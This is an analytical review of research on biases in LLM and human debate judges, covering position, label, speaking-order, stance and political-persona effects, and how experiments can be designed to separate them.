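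These votes depend partly on who is voting. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied debates about religion between debaters with different religious views, such as an atheist and a Christian. They looked at voters who shared one debater's views and had changed their minds about the claim, and tried to predict which debater had convinced them. A model given only whether each debater shared the voter's religious views was right 65.37% of the time, compared with 56.10% for always guessing the more common winning side.

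Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than the debaters' language. In this test the two were equal, since the best set of language features also scored 65.37%. That is still a problem for anyone using the votes as an answer key, because one fact about the voter predicted them as well as the language of the debate did.

An LLM judge may therefore disagree with the audience because it assessed the arguments better, or agree only because it shares the audience's beliefs.

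### The balanced test set

In the original debate.org data, Con spoke last in about 78% of the debates of three to five rounds. Con also won about 60% of the debates in the sample that Liu and colleagues drew from that data. A judge that favoured Con, or the last speaker, would look quite accurate on this data.

To separate these effects, the researchers picked 1,300 debates, with 325 for each combination of closing side and winning side (Pro or Con). They excluded forfeited debates and debates won by two votes or fewer.

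The researchers gave the model the speeches in their original order, each with its speaker's label, then instructed it to act as a debate evaluator and answer with only one of the two labels. The labels for Pro and Con were A and B, P and C, 1 and −1, or the words "Pro" and "Con". The researchers could change a side's label, or the order in which the question listed the labels, without changing the arguments.

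| Bias | What the researchers compared | GPT-3.5 favoured | GPT-4 favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Con listed second or first in the question | Second | Second |
| Label bias | The same side under different labels | B over A, −1 over 1 | B over A, −1 over 1 |
| Speaking-order bias | Debates that Pro closed and debates that Con closed | The closing side | The closing side, less strongly |
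| Stance bias | Pro and Con verdicts with everything else balanced | Pro | Con |

Both models date from November 2023, so the results are not a guide to current judges. The researchers left Llama 2 70B out of the bias tests because it predicted the audience's verdict too poorly.

### The order of the names and the choice of labels

Liu and colleagues measured position bias by comparing GPT's verdicts when the question always listed Con second with its verdicts when the order was random. With the labels A and B, always listing Con second changed GPT-4's verdict from Pro to Con in 54 debates and from Con to Pro in 6. For GPT-3.5, the numbers were 86 and 25. A random order already puts Con second about half the time, so reversing the order in every debate would probably have changed about twice as many verdicts. GPT-4's preference for second place is the opposite of the first-place preference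 that Wang and colleagues found in 2023, though the model version, prompt and task all differed.

Labels had larger effects, particularly when they were numbers. The researchers swapped the two sides' labels and counted the debates in which the model chose the same label both times, which meant it had picked a different winner.

| Labels | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B in 178 debates, A in 59 | B in 36, A in 4 |
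| P and C | C in 99, P in 166 | C in 134, P in 6 |
| 1 and −1 | −1 in 556, 1 in 33 | −1 in 166, 1 in 11 |

GPT-3.5 picked whichever side was labelled −1 as the winner in more than four out of ten debates. This is unexpected, since −1 looks more like a loser's score. The paper's main text reports no significant preference between the labels P and C in GPT-3.5, but a test in the appendix finds one.

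Liu and colleagues also tried the labels M and N, which are adjacent in the alphabet but which people rarely use to rank things. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between them, so the researchers suspect that the bias comes from how people normally use a pair of labels rather than from alphabetical order.

Swapping the labels "Pro" and "Con" is a less clean test because the speeches reveal which side is which. A model might ignore the false labels and answer according to the speeches, giving the same answer before and after the swap. But that should produce repeated "Pro" answers as well as repeated "Con" answers. GPT-4 repeated "Con" in 581 debates and "Pro" in only 6, so it seems to have also preferred the word "Con" itself.

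The most extreme result comes from a much smaller test on IQ2, a collection of public debates with a host and an audience. Liu and colleagues selected 52 of these debates, again with equal numbers of Pro and Con wins, and asked GPT-4 to judge them with four versions of the question.

| Con's label | Con's place in the question | Debates in which GPT-4 named Con |
|---|---|---|
| B | Second | 49 of 52 |
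| B | First | 18 of 52 |
| A | Second | 18 of 52 |
| A | First | 2 of 52 |

The speeches were identical in all four rows, but rearranging two letters took Con from winning nearly every debate to losing nearly every one. Transcripts in this collection average about 17,600 words, eleven times the debate.org average, and GPT-4 may have been so poor at telling who was winning that the wording of the question determined its verdict. This would fit the earlier finding that position matters most when a judge has weak grounds for choosing.

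### The closing side

The researchers could not change the speaking order within a debate, so they compared different debates to study its effect. The question always listed Pro first, and in the results below, A stands for Pro and B for Con.

| Judge | Closing side | Named Pro | Named Con | Share for Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pro | 389 | 253 | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Con | 215 | 427 | 33.5% |
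| GPT-4 | Pro | 359 | 291 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4 | Con | 293 | 356 | 45.1% |

The audience gave Pro half the wins in both groups of debates. A preference for the label B, or for the second name, would lower Pro's share in both rows for a model, so it can't easily explain the gap between the rows, which is 27 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose the closing side in 816 of 1,284 debates (64%), and GPT-4 in 715 of 1,299 (55%).

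A label could still outweigh the effect of closing. When Pro was labeled 1 and Con −1, GPT-3.5 named Pro the winner in 37% of the debates that Pro closed and 11% of those that Con closed. Closing helped Pro, but not nearly enough to offset the bias toward −1.

This is weaker evidence than the label test, in which each debate served as its own control. Pro seldom closed on debate.org, and the debates where it did may be unusual in other ways. In the IQ2 debates, GPT-4 named Pro in 11 of the 26 that Pro closed and 7 of the 26 that Con closed, a difference that could easily be chance.

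Treating 50% as the correct rate for choosing the closing side is also a problem, because the researchers balanced the set by the audience's verdicts, which are partly luck. The closing side won 67.53% of the original debates. Suppose a second audience with the same tastes agrees with the first on 90% of the debates that the closing side won. To favour the closing side in 67.53% of debates overall, it must also pick that side in about 21% of the debates that the closing side lost. On a balanced set, it would then choose the closing side (90 + 21) / 2 ≈ 55% of the time.

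That is also GPT-4's rate. The 90% is invented, but the calculation shows that GPT-4 may have favoured the last speaker no more than the human voters did. GPT-3.5's 64% is harder to explain this way, because two audiences would have to agree on only about 65% of debates, and GPT-3.5 agreed with the real audience more often than that.

### Whether favouring the last speaker is a mistake

Suppose Ben wins the uniform debate because nobody answered his point about self-expression. A judge who gives him credit for that is responding to something in the debate. An unanswered objection leaves Ana's case weaker in the transcript than an answered one would, and debaters know the speaking order before they start. Liang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have favoured the last team in their tests because that team could refute all the others without being refuted itself.

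The opposite view is that the verdict should reflect the fact that Ana never had the chance to reply. If the judge is supposed to decide which side has the better arguments, and not just who was ahead when the debate stopped, it should take into account how Ana could have answered. Carro and colleagues call the second speaker's extra opportunity an unjustified advantage. So the unfairness may lie in the format, and a judge that reads the transcript correctly will carry it into the verdict.

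Whether a judge should favour the closing side depends on the judge's job. A judge predicting debate.org votes should favour it somewhat, since the voters did, but one choosing between policies should correct for who spoke last. Liu and colleagues asked the models only for "the winner", which does not specify either job. In their preliminary tests, adding a definition of winning made no significant difference to the models' performance.

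Speaking last may not be what won the original debates, either. On DebateArt, a similar site that Liang and colleagues studied, one user proposes a debate and another can choose whether to accept it. If debate.org worked the same way, and the user who accepted usually spoke second, closing speakers could have won more often because they had picked claims that were easy to attack. People also don't always favour the last speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

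Simultaneous debates can help separate the effect of an argument's content from the effect of its position. Both debaters write their speeches for a round without seeing each other's. Neither can reply until the next round, so a researcher can swap the two speeches within each round and still have a coherent debate. A judge that favours whichever speech comes second on the page is showing ordinary position bias. If it favours the second speaker only in sequential debates, the chance to reply is the likelier cause.

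Carro and colleagues ran both sequential and simultaneous debates and found that their judge favoured the second speaker in the sequential ones. They averaged the simultaneous results over the two orders, which is right for ranking debaters but means the results don't show whether order also affected the judge in that format.

An even more direct test would be to replace Ben's closing speech with a few polite sentences that add no argument, and see how much of his advantage remains. If he still benefits from speaking last, the benefit comes from his position rather than his arguments. The researcher could also write a short reply for Ana and put it after Ben's speech. A fair judge should change its verdict if the reply is good and keep it if the reply is empty, while a judge with a crude preference for the last speaker would move towards Ana either way. Researchers can run both tests without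 deciding in advance how much the last word should count.

### What remains after balancing

Liu and colleagues randomised both the labels and their order on the balanced set. If the only influences had been the labels, their order and which side spoke last, the verdicts should have split evenly between Pro and Con. But GPT-3.5 still named Pro too often, and GPT-4 still named Con too often.

The researchers compare GPT-3.5's tilt towards Pro with confirmation bias, since Pro is the side that agrees with the claim. This is plausible, but GPT-4 tilts the other way, so confirmation bias can't be a general account of how LLMs judge debates. Other differences between the sides could contribute, such as one side tending to write in a style that a model rates more highly.

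Stance bias, a tendency to favor Pro or Con, is different from political leaning. A liberal judge would presumably lean to Con on "Abortion should be illegal" and to Pro on "Gay marriage should be legal." If a dataset has enough claims of each kind, the judge could have a strong political leaning whose effects cancel out, leaving no stance bias. To detect the leaning, a researcher would need to record which political side each debater was defending.

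Prompting GPT-3.5 to avoid position bias may have introduced a new bias. In a pilot, the researchers asked the model to write an evaluation before giving its verdict, as Wang and colleagues had recommended for reducing position bias, and told it not to let order influence it. Its verdicts shifted towards Pro by more than they did when the researchers randomised the order of the names. Since Con was always second in the question, the prompt seems to have created a bias in the other direction rather than removed a preference for second place. The pilot covered only one pair of labels, and the researchers left a firm answer to later work.

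### Did GPT-4 judge better than people?

The paper's abstract says that LLMs exceed human performance at evaluating debates. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) repeated the claim about GPT-4 when discussing which model to use as a judge. The evidence for the claim is rather limited.

| Judge | Debates | Agreement with the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the closing side | 6,058 | 67.53% |
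| GPT-3.5, best labels | 1,500 | 82.04% |
| GPT-4, worst labels | 1,500 | 79.72% |
| GPT-4, best labels | 1,500 | 86.22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 79.73% |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 84.00% |
| First human | 75 | 77.33% |
| Second human | 75 | 78.67% |

The 1,500 debates kept the original mix, in which Con won more often and usually spoke last. GPT-4's best score, 86.22%, is almost 19 points above what always picking the last speaker would achieve, so it was certainly doing more than that. But this was the highest of four results that differed only in their labels. With the most natural labels, "Pro" and "Con", GPT-4 scored slightly below an earlier trained model, which reached 80.04% on a different sample.

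The two human judges co-wrote the paper, and each judged 75 debates alone. On those debates, GPT-4 agreed with the audience 63 times and the humans 58 and 59 times. A difference of four or five debates could easily be luck. GPT-3.5 agreed with the audience about as often as the humans did.

Disagreement among voters also limits how well a person can score. The three-round debates averaged about ten votes each and a winning margin of 5.5. If nobody voted for a tie, that is roughly 7.8 votes to 2.3, so a voter picked at random would side with the majority about 77% of the time. The two authors did about as well. A model can do better by predicting what most people would say, which is useful but isn't the same as being a better judge of arguments.

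The choice of debates also matters. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (Li, Durmus and Cardie, 2020) removed ties and one-vote wins, and its best model reached 77.28%. Liu and colleagues later removed two-vote wins too, which leaves clearer cases.

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) included close debates. They used 833 political debates from the same website, required at least three votes but no minimum margin, and allowed "Tie" as a verdict. GPT-4 matched the majority 60.50% of the time, and individual voters did so 60.69% of the time. Guessing among three options would score 33.3%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 86.22%. But the gap between GPT-4 and people is almost gone, and this comparison uses far more human verdicts.

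Accuracy on the original mix is also a poor measure of bias, because favoring the side that won more often lowers the score very little. When the labels were 1 and −1, GPT-3.5 named Con the winner in at least 77% of the 1,500 debates, though Con had won only 60%, and it still scored 72.08%.

The researchers found a similar problem when they asked for the loser instead of the winner. GPT-4's accuracy fell only to 80.94%, but GPT-3.5's fell to 37.72%. Con was labeled B, so a model that always answered "B" would name Con the loser every time and score about 40%. GPT-3.5 probably did something close to this, because the preference for B that had favored Con when the question asked for the winner now counted against it.

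### Later benchmarks of debate judging

Results from later studies are mixed and depend a good deal on how much of a debate the model has to judge. The easiest task is judging a single speech. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Some models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another.

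Larger models were better judges up to a point. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly, but o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, also did worse than expected. Stronger judges usually ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen gave human speeches about 4, as the human raters did, but gave speeches by the old GPT-2 model about 1.5, almost two points less than people had given them. This difference matters to a developer who sets a pass mark rather than only ranking the speeches.

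Five of the best judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches. The comparison also wasn't quite fair on style, because the human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an introduction and a summary.

Judging opening speeches avoids most of the difficulty described above, because nobody has replied yet. Sternlicht and colleagues say that judging debates with several turns remains an open challenge.

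Full competition debates are much harder to judge. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 32 debates in the British Parliamentary format, in which four teams give two speeches each. Trained judges had ranked the teams and scored the speakers, so the standard is expert opinion rather than a popular vote. The models also received a judging manual, and the whole input averaged about 32,000 tokens.

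GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 placed each team about one rank from its true position on average, compared with 1.25 ranks for a random ranking of four teams. The models' speaker scores were within five points of the official score about 70% of the time. Official scores average 80.25 with a standard deviation of 2.69, so if they follow a bell curve, giving every speaker 80 would come that close about 94% of the time.

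Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024 with 22 debates in the same format. They ran GPT-4 three times on each debate, and it named the team that spoke last in 56 of the 66 runs. Choosing at random among the actual winners would have named that team in 10.5 runs on average. GPT-4 was right 34.85% of the time, compared with about 43% for a random choice among all the teams. The chance rate is that high because two teams advance from the earlier knockout rounds, so most of these debates had two winners.

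The paper's remedy, also called Debatrix, has the model analyse one speech at a time and keep notes on the earlier ones. It does this separately for argument, sources, language and the clash between teams, then combines the results. Using GPT-3.5, it spread its verdicts much more evenly and was right 51.52% of the time. That is clearly better than GPT-4 reading the whole debate at once, but well below the 73% a judge would score by always naming the opening opposition team, which won 16 of the 22 debates. The benchmark can show that a model judges badly, but with so few debates and such uneven winners, a good score is weak evidence that it judges well.

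Agreement between judges on a ranking can be less reassuring than it looks, because judges can agree that one debater is much stronger than another and still disagree about many individual debates. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six of seven judge models ranked the same four debaters identically. But the debaters ranged from Mistral Large to the much smaller Mistral 7B, and one judge gave these two 209 and 93 wins respectively.

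The more recent judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) decided legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 chose the first party 50.9% of the time, almost an even split, but reversing the order still changed its verdict in 17% of trials.

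## Speaking order, identity and politics in later debate studies

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the closing side, but they had to compare different debates and treat audience votes as the correct verdicts. Later researchers avoided one or both of these problems by having LLMs debate each other, often on questions with known answers. Some found an advantage for whoever speaks first. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the studies measured different things.

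### Swapping the sides of a whole debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two LLMs argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked whether each quote was genuine. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it had only the question and the two answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

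Both sides wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, and each debater received a transcript that put its own speeches first, whatever the order in the judge's copy. The researchers could therefore swap the two sides throughout without changing the speeches. They gave the LLM judges both versions of every debate and averaged the accuracy. A judge that always answers "A" is right in one of the two versions, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

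The swap changes three things at once: which side has the label A, which answer comes first in the question, and which speech comes first in each round. Averaging across the swap cancels all three, which is what a developer needs, but it can't show which one caused the bias. Liu and colleagues had separated the label from the order in the question.

On a set of 47 questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy depended on the order more than any other judge's. Khan and colleagues say that people showed minimal position bias in contrast to LLMs, but elsewhere they say that GPT-4-Turbo and people were similarly biased, except that people were more biased when they had no debate to read. The contrast therefore seems to apply mainly to the weaker models.

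When the swap changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, the model was less confident on average, but in 25% of those cases it was still over 98% confident, so a developer can't find the unstable verdicts just by looking for low confidence. The researchers had expected the model to be close to undecided in these debates. A probability of 98% corresponds to log odds of about 3.9. If the log odds are 3.9 for one side before the swap and 3.9 for the other side after it, the speeches contributed nothing on balance and position contributed all 3.9.

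Khan and colleagues also found that their LLM judges were overconfident in general, while people were underconfident, and that the LLM judges sometimes believed quotes the software had marked as unverified. When GPT-4-Turbo judged debaters who aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments tended to win more often. Swapping doesn't correct for length, so the researchers rejected speeches shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

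### Ranking arguments by a formal method

A question about a story has a right answer, but a debate about school uniforms doesn't. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, used a formal method called QuAD to supply an answer key for such debates. It starts from a map of which arguments attack or support which others. Every argument begins with a score of 0.5, supporters raise the score and attackers lower it. For an argument with attackers and no supporters, the score is

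s = 0.5 × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the attackers' own scores. A strong attack therefore does more damage than a weak one.

In the uniform debate, Ana's point about second-hand exchanges has no attackers, so it keeps its 0.5. Her point attacks Ben's point about the cost of buying a uniform, which falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Ben's weakened point still attacks Ana's opening argument about poorer families, which ends at 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Ben's argument about self-expression has no attackers, so it also keeps its 0.5.

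The last argument in a debate never has an attacker, since nobody speaks after it. QuAD therefore gives some credit for having the last word, as a human voter might. It also doesn't account for how good each argument is in itself, so Ben's point about self-expression would have scored the same if it had been ridiculous.

Sanayei and colleagues gave four models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) the arguments as a numbered list, without the map, and asked for a ranking from strongest to weakest. They compared the rankings with QuAD's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. On 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 when the prompt included three examples with worked reasoning.

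They then divided each debate into quarters, from the earliest arguments to the latest.

| Prompt | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Three examples | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Three examples with reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The uneven results measure how well a model ordered the arguments within each quarter. The paper calls them positional bias, but they don't show a preference for early or late arguments, because a model could put every late argument at the top of its list and still order them correctly among themselves.

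The differences are also less reliable than they look, because the debates average 13 arguments and a quarter typically has only three or four. With three items and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and swapping two items changes it by at least 0.5. The table shows at most that accuracy didn't rise steadily towards the end of a debate.

Sanayei and colleagues got a clearer result in a further test, where they shuffled the arguments but kept the map of attacks and supports the same, so QuAD's ranking did not change. With the best prompt, Llama 3 70B's correlation with that ranking fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on scenes from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. This supports Carro and colleagues' decision not to swap speeches that reply to each other, because a changed verdict might mean only that the judge had lost track of who was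 answering whom.

### When the first speaker also has a vote

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found a large advantage for speaking first, but in a different kind of debate. Three LLMs discussed a multiple-choice question for four rounds, each reading everything said so far. No model had to defend a side, and there was no judge. The group's answer was the majority choice in the last round.

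Two of the three speakers were copies of a weaker model, and the third was a stronger model. The stronger model spoke either first or last. The researchers tested ten pairings of models on about 800 questions from four benchmarks.

To measure influence, they asked each model to answer alone, then kept only the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the group ended with one of their two answers. The strong model's influence is the share of those questions on which the group adopted its answer. For example, if the models disagree on 50 questions, and the group ends with the strong model's answer on 30, the weak model's on 15 and some other answer on 5, the strong model's influence is 30/45, or 67%.

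| | Strong model speaks first | Strong model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Group's accuracy | 68.78% | 66.43% |

The strong model had 21 points more influence when it spoke first, but the group's accuracy was only 2.3 points higher. About 45% of the questions counted towards influence, so the 21-point difference amounts to roughly 9% of all questions. On many of those, the group must have swapped one wrong answer for another, or lost a correct answer that the weak model had supplied. Whichever model spoke first, the group was more accurate than the strong model alone, which scored 62.32%.

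Speaking first may not be the whole cause. When the strong model spoke last, it had already read answers from two copies of the same weak model, which would often have agreed, so it often faced a majority that it didn't face when it spoke first. Putting the strong model between the two weak ones would help separate the effect of that majority from the effect of going first.

Part of the effect seems to come from models giving in to others. When Xu and colleagues put the strong model last and told it to be less agreeable, its influence rose by 9.55 points and the group's accuracy by 1.64 points. When they told it to be more agreeable, its influence fell by 11.07 points and the group's accuracy by 5.13 points.

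In the group, the speakers also vote, so the first speaker can win by changing what the others say and think. In a judged debate, Ana can't win that way, because Ben keeps arguing Con whatever she says, and neither of them has a vote. The judge reads a finished transcript and has no answer of its own to give up in front of the others. An early speech could still affect the judge, but the study of group influence doesn't measure that.

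Xu and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, by Zhang et al., in which models wrote their views independently and the researchers changed only the order in which the other models received them. The views placed later had more influence. So going first can help a speaker steer the discussion even when later text has more effect on a reader.

### Human judges and four detective stories

The 2026 paper *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* does measure verdicts. Its 369 human judges read debates between LLMs about who was guilty in a detective story. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper describes the speaking order as balanced and the effect as unconfounded.

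Speaking order was balanced only across stories, with the correct side speaking first in two of the four and second in the other two. Each story kept the same order throughout, so comparing the orders also means comparing different pairs of stories. The table gives the accuracy of the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed. It also gives how many of the six LLM judges were right about the ordinary version of each debate, which had no added manipulative rhetoric.

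| Story | Correct side spoke | Human accuracy | LLM judges right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

People judged most accurately in the two stories where the correct side spoke first. Speaking first may help, or those stories may have been easier. If order had no effect, choosing two of the four stories at random to have the correct side speak first would pick the two easiest one time in six. The paper's very small p-value comes from counting hundreds of judges as independent evidence, but for this question the only independent cases are the four stories.

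The LLM judges showed no sign of the same advantage. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so they chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. This sample is much smaller and has the same confound, but the results are a reason not to assume that a human order effect would carry over to a model.

The researchers could have avoided the problem fairly easily. When they rewrote one side's speeches to add manipulative rhetoric, they left the other side's unchanged, so the speeches didn't depend on the opponent's exact words. They could probably have swapped the two speeches in each stage and still had a coherent debate. Giving the swapped version to half of the judges on each story would have separated the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story.

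If people did favour the first speaker in the detective debates, that could still be consistent with a preference for the closing side on debate.org. On debate.org, the last speaker could answer everything the opponent had written, and the opponent could not respond. In the detective debates, both sides' rebuttals answered arguments from the previous stage and could not add new evidence, so speaking last gave little extra opportunity to reply. An early account of the crime might then matter more, because the reader would interpret the rest of the debate in light of it. This is only a possible explanation, since the four stories don't establish that speaking order had an effect.

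### Partisan debaters drift

Speaking order also matters in political debates between LLMs, though the effect may not last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) told one model to be a Republican, another to be a Democrat and a third simply to be an American. The three gave opening statements on abortion, climate change, gun violence or illegal immigration, debated for ten rounds and then summed up. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated each speaker's attitude to the issue from 1 to 7 after every round.

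The researchers tried all six speaking orders and found that order had significant effects in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three speakers began further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. Whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had gone first made little difference by the closing statements. In the study of group answers, the first-speaker advantage lasted through four rounds, but those speakers were trying to agree on an answer, while the partisans had identities to maintain.

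For their main experiments, Bandaru and colleagues put the neutral speaker first, then the Republican, then the Democrat. The Republican speakers moved towards the Democrats during the debate, while the Democrats and the neutral speakers stayed near their starting positions. The neutral speakers were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans throughout. The Democrat spoke last in every round, which could have contributed to the Republicans' drift, though the test of six orders suggests that order mattered less as the debate went on.

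A 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues had already found a similar pattern. According to Bandaru and colleagues, simulated partisans using three different models all drifted towards a left-leaning position, which Taubenfeld and colleagues attributed to the models' own biases. The speakers in that study rated their own attitudes. Bandaru and colleagues avoided this by using a separate model for the ratings.

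The separate rater could have a political leaning too, since Mistral 7B was one of the models that drifted left in the 2024 study. A constant bias could not produce the drift, because a rater that always scored speeches half a point too far to the left would shift every round equally. But it could make a speaker in the middle of the scale look left-leaning.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that attitudes did not strengthen when all the partisans came from the same party, but Bandaru and colleagues found that they did on some topics. What the other speakers say can therefore affect attitudes, as well as the drift towards the model's own leaning.

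Neither finding shows that better arguments changed the Republican speaker's position. The persona takes up a few lines at the start of a prompt that grows with every speech, so its effect might weaken. A test could have the Republican speaker restate its position for ten rounds with no opponent. If its position drifted just as far, the Democrat's arguments would not be the cause.

The timing of the final shift also suggests that persuasion isn't the whole explanation. Bandaru and colleagues compared debates that ended with an announced closing statement with debates that ended with another ordinary round. They measured the last shift with

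R = (A_mean − A_final) / (A_mean − A_first),

where A_first and A_final are a speaker's attitudes at the beginning and end, and A_mean is the average over the rounds between. A value of 1 means the speaker returned to its opening attitude, and a negative value means it moved further away. The Republican average was −2.18 with a closing statement and −0.03 without one, so merely announcing the end was associated with a large extra shift.

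The size of that shift is hard to interpret because the denominator can be tiny. A speaker that opens at 2.0, averages 2.1 and ends at 2.5 has an R of −4, although it has moved only half a point on a seven-point scale.

### Bias in the debaters or bias in the judge

A judge can look biased when a debater drifts from its assigned position. Suppose an LLM takes both sides of a debate on the minimum wage and gradually concedes points whenever it argues the right-wing side. A fair judge would then pick the left-wing side as the winner most of the time.

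Khan and colleagues found that their LLM debaters often conceded like this on factual questions when they had to defend the wrong answer, and changed the prompts and questions to reduce it. They also warn that such concessions inflate a judge's accuracy, since it is easy to choose between a debater who is arguing and one who has given up.

If the left-wing debater argues better by 0.8 in log odds and the judge is neutral, the judge will pick the left-wing side about 69% of the time. The result is the same if the two sides argue equally well and the judge leans left by 0.8. The verdicts alone therefore can't distinguish better arguments from a biased judge. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep the speeches the same and change the judge, or keep the judge and change the speeches.

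Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Bias in the Mirror*, came closer to testing the judge. They asked a model how far it agreed with a statement, from −10 to 10, then had two copies of the same model debate the statement in four speeches. Another copy, with no assigned side, read the debate and answered the question again. The statements came from the Political Compass Test, with added ones about conspiracy theories and nonsense such as the health benefits of drawing circles rather than triangles.

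Across 14 test settings, the average shift after a debate ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points. Rewording the question shifted the answers by 0.09 to 2.19 points, less than the debate did in 13 of the 14 settings. So most of these models' stated opinions were less fixed than they would appear from a single questionnaire, although a few barely moved.

The researchers also ran debates in which the side that agreed with the model's original opinion argued badly and stammered. A model that responds to the quality of arguments should move further from its original opinion in these debates than in fair ones. The average shift was larger than in the fair debates in nine of the 14 settings and smaller in five. In those five, either the model responded little to how well each side argued or the fair debate had already moved it a long way.

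This measures the reader's opinion on the issue, not its verdict on the debate. A judge can fairly say that Ana argued better and still oppose school uniforms. A judge can also change its opinion a little but show bias by always naming the side it started with. The same model also wrote both sides of the debate, so the shift would be affected if it argued one side less well. Rennard and colleagues show how much a model's own arguments persuade it, which is useful to know about a judge but doesn't show whether its verdicts are fair.

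### A test that crosses persona, topic and side

None of these political experiments measured how a judge's assigned identity changes its verdict on the same speeches. A direct test would have the same model judge one set of finished debates several times, for example as a lifelong Democrat, as a lifelong Republican and with no persona. The prompt should ask who argued better rather than how the persona would vote, because a predicted vote is supposed to change with the persona.

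The test also has to separate political leaning from stance bias, the preference for Pro or Con that Liu and colleagues found. If the left-wing debater is always Pro, a judge that is biased toward Pro will look left-wing. Reversing the claim solves this without changing the speeches. A debater who wants a higher minimum wage is Pro on "The minimum wage should be raised" and Con on "The minimum wage should not be raised". The speeches would need to avoid the words "Pro" and "Con". Both sides should also write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues had them do, so that the order of the speeches can be reversed too.

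For each debate, let L be the log odds that the judge names the left-wing debater as the winner. A simple model is

L = q + m + p + sx + by.

Here q is how much better the left-wing debater argued, m is the judge's own leaning and p is the effect of the persona. The judge's preference for Pro is s, and x is 1 when the left-wing debater is Pro and −1 when that debater is Con. The preference for whichever speech comes second on the page is b, and y is 1 when the left-wing speech comes second and −1 when it comes first. Averaging over the two speech orders removes b. The numbers below are invented results for one debate after this averaging.

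| Judge's persona | Left-wing debater is Pro | Left-wing debater is Con |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1.3 (79%) | 0.7 (67%) |
| Republican | 0.3 (57%) | −0.3 (43%) |

The columns differ by 0.6, so the preference for Pro is half of that, 0.3. The rows differ by 1.0, which is the effect of changing the persona from Republican to Democrat. Since the speeches are the same in all four cells, neither difference can come from how well the debaters argued. A persona with an irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour, would show whether adding any text at all has an effect.

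The average of the four cells is 0.5. If the two personas push equally hard in opposite directions, this average equals q + m, the quality of the left-wing speeches plus the judge's own leaning. Swapping cannot separate the two, because the left-wing speeches remain left-wing in every version. The researcher needs an outside view of who argued better, such as a panel with equal numbers from each side of politics, though people may reasonably disagree about whether that panel is neutral.

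Adapting the bad debates from *Bias in the Mirror* would avoid part of this difficulty. The researcher could remove the best argument from the left-wing speech, then restore it and remove a comparable one from the right-wing speech. A fair judge should penalise both sides about equally. If the judge lowers the left-wing side's log odds by 1.5 but the right-wing side's by only 0.4, it is more lenient towards the right-wing side. The researcher still has to decide which arguments are comparable, but people on opposite sides may agree on that more easily than on who won.

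The same personas should also judge debates with known, nonpolitical answers, like those about the science-fiction stories. Gupta and colleagues found that political personas could make a model worse at subjects unrelated to politics, and a judge that follows arguments less well may give different verdicts without favouring either party. In the story debates, the text shows which answer is right, and a Democrat and a Republican should both choose it.
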